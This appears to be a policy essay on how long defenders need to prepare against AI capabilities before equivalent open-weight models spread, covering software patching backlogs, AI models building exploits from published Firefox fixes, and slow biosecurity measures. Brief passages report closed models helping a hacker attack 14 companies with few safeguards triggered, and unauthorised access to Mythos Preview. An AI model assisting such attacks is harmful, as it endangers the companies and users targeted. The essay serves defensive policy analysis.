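*E* = *W* + *B* − *L*

Here *L* is the diffusion lag, and the defence time is the sum of *W*, how long defenders wait before they start, and *B*, how long the work takes. If *E* is zero or negative, the protection is ready in time. With a four-month lag, a company that needs three months to fix its software finishes a month early if it starts at once. If it waits six months before starting, it is exposed for five months.

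### Where the idea comes from

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why capabilities spread after a delay. Better chips and algorithms keep lowering the cost of training a model to a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper training lets more people reach that level (the access effect) and lets the biggest spenders train more capable models than before (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities first.

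Pilz and colleagues argue that society's ability to limit the harm depends on the time between that discovery and the capability's spread to malicious or irresponsible people. Publishing a model's weights shortens this time. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) proposed complementing efforts to limit the spread with adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent.

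In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls this lag an adaptation buffer, a limited time in which people know what malicious actors will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. She contrasts the frontier, which only a few companies can reach, with a fixed capability such as helping a novice engineer smallpox. A fixed capability gets harder to keep out of reach every year because it keeps getting cheaper to reproduce.

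Toner sees two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay the date when a capability becomes widely available, which raises *L*. Better forecasting lets defenders start sooner, which lowers *W* and can make it negative if they start before the capability exists. OpenAI gave this kind of advance warning in early 2025, when it wrote that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

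### Defence time in cyber

Finding flaws is now the quick part of securing software. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox that April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to more capable models and better methods for directing them and filtering out false reports.

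Repairs take longer, especially in open-source software that volunteers maintain. Someone has to confirm each flaw, report it, and write and test a fix. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported.

The backlog has since grown. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) found that by 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source maintainers, who had published fixes for 629, or about 12%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, because it includes only entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has some interest in criticising a rival source of findings.

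The 12% probably makes maintainers look slower than they are, since many reports were recent and some didn't need a fix. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports didn't describe vulnerabilities. But checking false reports takes time that maintainers could spend on real flaws.

These figures leave out what Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products, where they don't depend on volunteers. Anthropic says the project found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), but that count doesn't show how many were fixed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that outsiders had to take Anthropic's claims on trust because it refused to release details.

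Users then have to install the fixes. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's managed update service, as one of the faster systems. It typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's enrolled devices, and forces a restart on day 11. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that many organisations test patches first to avoid crashes, and that some fixes require downtime. Industrial control systems and medical devices are among the slowest to be patched, because operators may have to wait for a fixed maintenance window or for the manufacturer.

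### Published fixes as a guide for attackers

Publishing a fix can put users at risk, because attackers can study it to find the flaw it repairs. This used to take scarce expertise. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. In their own tests, the AI model Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 8 of 18 Firefox fixes in about 12 hours. Mozilla took a median of 19 days to release these fixes to users after publishing them.

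By October, an open-weight model could exploit the same wait. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack could steal a file from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. An attack cost about $1,000 in computing to build, and the fastest took 12 hours.

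The $1,000 is the cost of an attack once the setup exists. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment, and about as much on Chrome without success. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the team reported it. Future attacks should therefore be harder, though Ament and colleagues expect more capable open-weight models to make the threat worse.

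Mozilla had already moved its smaller updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. If it publishes fixes evenly through the week and ships each one in the next weekly update, an attacker who needs two days would still be ready before the update in five cases out of seven. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, which would remove that head start.

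A longer lag gives defenders time to fix existing flaws and change how they release updates, but it can't solve this problem by itself. New flaws will still turn up after an equally capable open-weight model is public, and each published fix can then leave defenders only hours or days to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. Digital Today cites a Google report in which attackers exploited one flaw less than ten hours after its disclosure.

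### Defence time in biology

Teran (2026) writes in *AIxBio Horizon Scan* that biological vulnerabilities are "drastically harder to patch" than software flaws. The main defences depend on laws, factories and clinical trials.

DNA synthesis screening has the clearest timetable. President Biden's AI executive order of October 2023 included screening rules, but the American framework was still voluntary in early 2026. On 4 February 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would require suppliers to screen orders and verify customers' identities. That spring, Teran was unsure whether the bill would advance through Congress within 6 to 18 months.

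Open-weight models had probably matched the capabilities of the first closed models with strong biological safeguards by January 2026, before the senators introduced the bill. If Congress passed the bill a year after its introduction and the rules took effect a year later, screening would become mandatory about 32 months after Anthropic activated ASL-3.

Even then, Teran reports, screening may miss new sequences that AI tools design to function like known dangerous ones, because the bill relies on comparing orders with the known sequences. Researchers have proposed screening sequences by function instead.

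Vaccines take even longer. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and British and American regulators authorised the first vaccines 11 months later. Producing and distributing enough doses took much longer. Developers also can't make a vaccine for a specific new pathogen until they know what the pathogen is. As Toner suggests, governments can prepare by building factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine and by funding vaccines against many related viruses, such as a universal flu vaccine.

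She also suggests stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. Equipment is probably the quickest of these measures to put in place, because manufacturers already make it and good masks work against airborne diseases that nobody has predicted. Monitoring needs laboratories, trained staff and lasting funding.

### Four lags compared

The table shows how many months people would be exposed under four lags. The first two lags are close to Epoch AI's estimates for general ability and for cyber. The 32 months for DNA screening comes from the calculation above, and the other defence times are rough judgements. They assume defenders start promptly.

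| Defence | Defence time (months) | 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 12-month lag | 36-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large software company fixes its own products | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Volunteer projects clear their backlog | 18 | 14 | 11 | 6 | 0 |
| Stockpile of protective equipment | 24 | 20 | 17 | 12 | 0 |
| Mandatory DNA screening | 32 | 28 | 25 | 20 | 0 |
| Wider disease monitoring | 36 | 32 | 29 | 24 | 0 |
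| Replacement of devices that are hard to update | 60 | 56 | 53 | 48 | 24 |
| Broad vaccines and rapid production | 60 | 56 | 53 | 48 | 24 |

If the lag grew from 4 to 12 months, none of the six slower defences would be ready in time, but each period of exposure would be eight months shorter. A 36-month lag would be long enough for all but the last two.

In the table, a defence counts as useless until it is finished, which is too strict in some cases. Each repaired flaw or stored mask helps a little. Screening is closer to all-or-nothing, because a malicious buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

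### What a short lag is worth

Some writers conclude that restricting models is pointless and that governments should concentrate on defences. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wanted governments to prepare for a world where everyone has a model like Mythos on their desk. He cited a hacker with questionable skills who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in attacks on at least 14 companies. The two models flagged only ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions.

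The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that controlling nuclear weapons has required treaties, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. That control was at least partly enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that published model weights don't have.

Uren's example shows that safeguards on closed models can fail to stop ordinary hacking. It is weaker evidence that delaying open-weight releases achieves nothing, because the hacker didn't need an open model. Relying on defences also makes much more sense in cybersecurity, where some can be ready within months, than in biology.

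Even a short lag can prevent harm while it lasts. If exposure causes harm at a steady rate, each extra month of lag prevents a month of that harm. Greenblatt's very uncertain estimate is 100,000 expected deaths a year from open models that help amateurs make biological weapons. At that rate, one month of lag would prevent about 8,300 expected deaths.

Glasswing is the best practical example of a short lag being useful, since Mozilla and others repaired many flaws before GLM-5.3 became public. It is hard to tell how many attacks this prevented. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Defenders may have fixed the others in time, or attackers may never have wanted to use them.

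SecureBio calls the early access an ad hoc success because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. Restricted access also leaves out many defenders. The expanded programme that Anthropic announced on 6 October offers vetted security teams its newer models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer safeguards. By then, anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3 for more than a month. People can also get around restrictions. Teran mentions reports of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview within days of its announcement.

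The case for lengthening the lag is strongest in biology, where defences take years to develop. SecureBio wants a national standard that would keep advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default, and meaningful access to frontier models for independent evaluators, so that governments have warning of dangerous capabilities. Toner supports limited delays, such as keeping frontier models private for a time, but thinks an indefinite ban would be invasive and ineffective.

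So far, voluntary delays have been short. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, which is about the average time it took to patch one serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found.

A delay of years would be much harder to enforce. If training costs fell as fast as they did for the image classifier, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $46 million in 7 months and $1.9 million in 36. A 7-month delay might work if only a few large companies cooperated, but a 36-month delay would have to cover anyone with $2 million and the necessary skills. Costs for large language models may fall at a different rate, but a longer delay still has to cover more developers in more countries.

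Extra time also helps only if defenders use it. If a government secures another 12 months of lag but starts building defenses 12 months later, *L* and *W* both rise by 12 months and the exposure stays the same.

### When progress speeds up

The gap in capability is roughly the speed of progress multiplied by the lag, so the same lag in months means a larger gap when models improve faster. The four-month lag Epoch AI measured in 2026 amounted to eight index points. If models improved twice as fast, a four-month lag would amount to 16 points, or about twice the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

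A wider gap can help defenders who have access to closed models. Pilz and colleagues suggest that defenders could use stronger models to find software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker ones. This may not work in biology, where even a very capable protein model might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped design.

Laws, factories and clinical trials won't necessarily speed up when AI development does. If a new dangerous capability appears once a year and each defence takes two years to build, society has to build two defences at a time. If a new capability appears every six months, society has to build four at a time, even though the lag hasn't changed. Toner warns that adaptation might not be enough if AI advanced so quickly that several new threats arrived within a few years.
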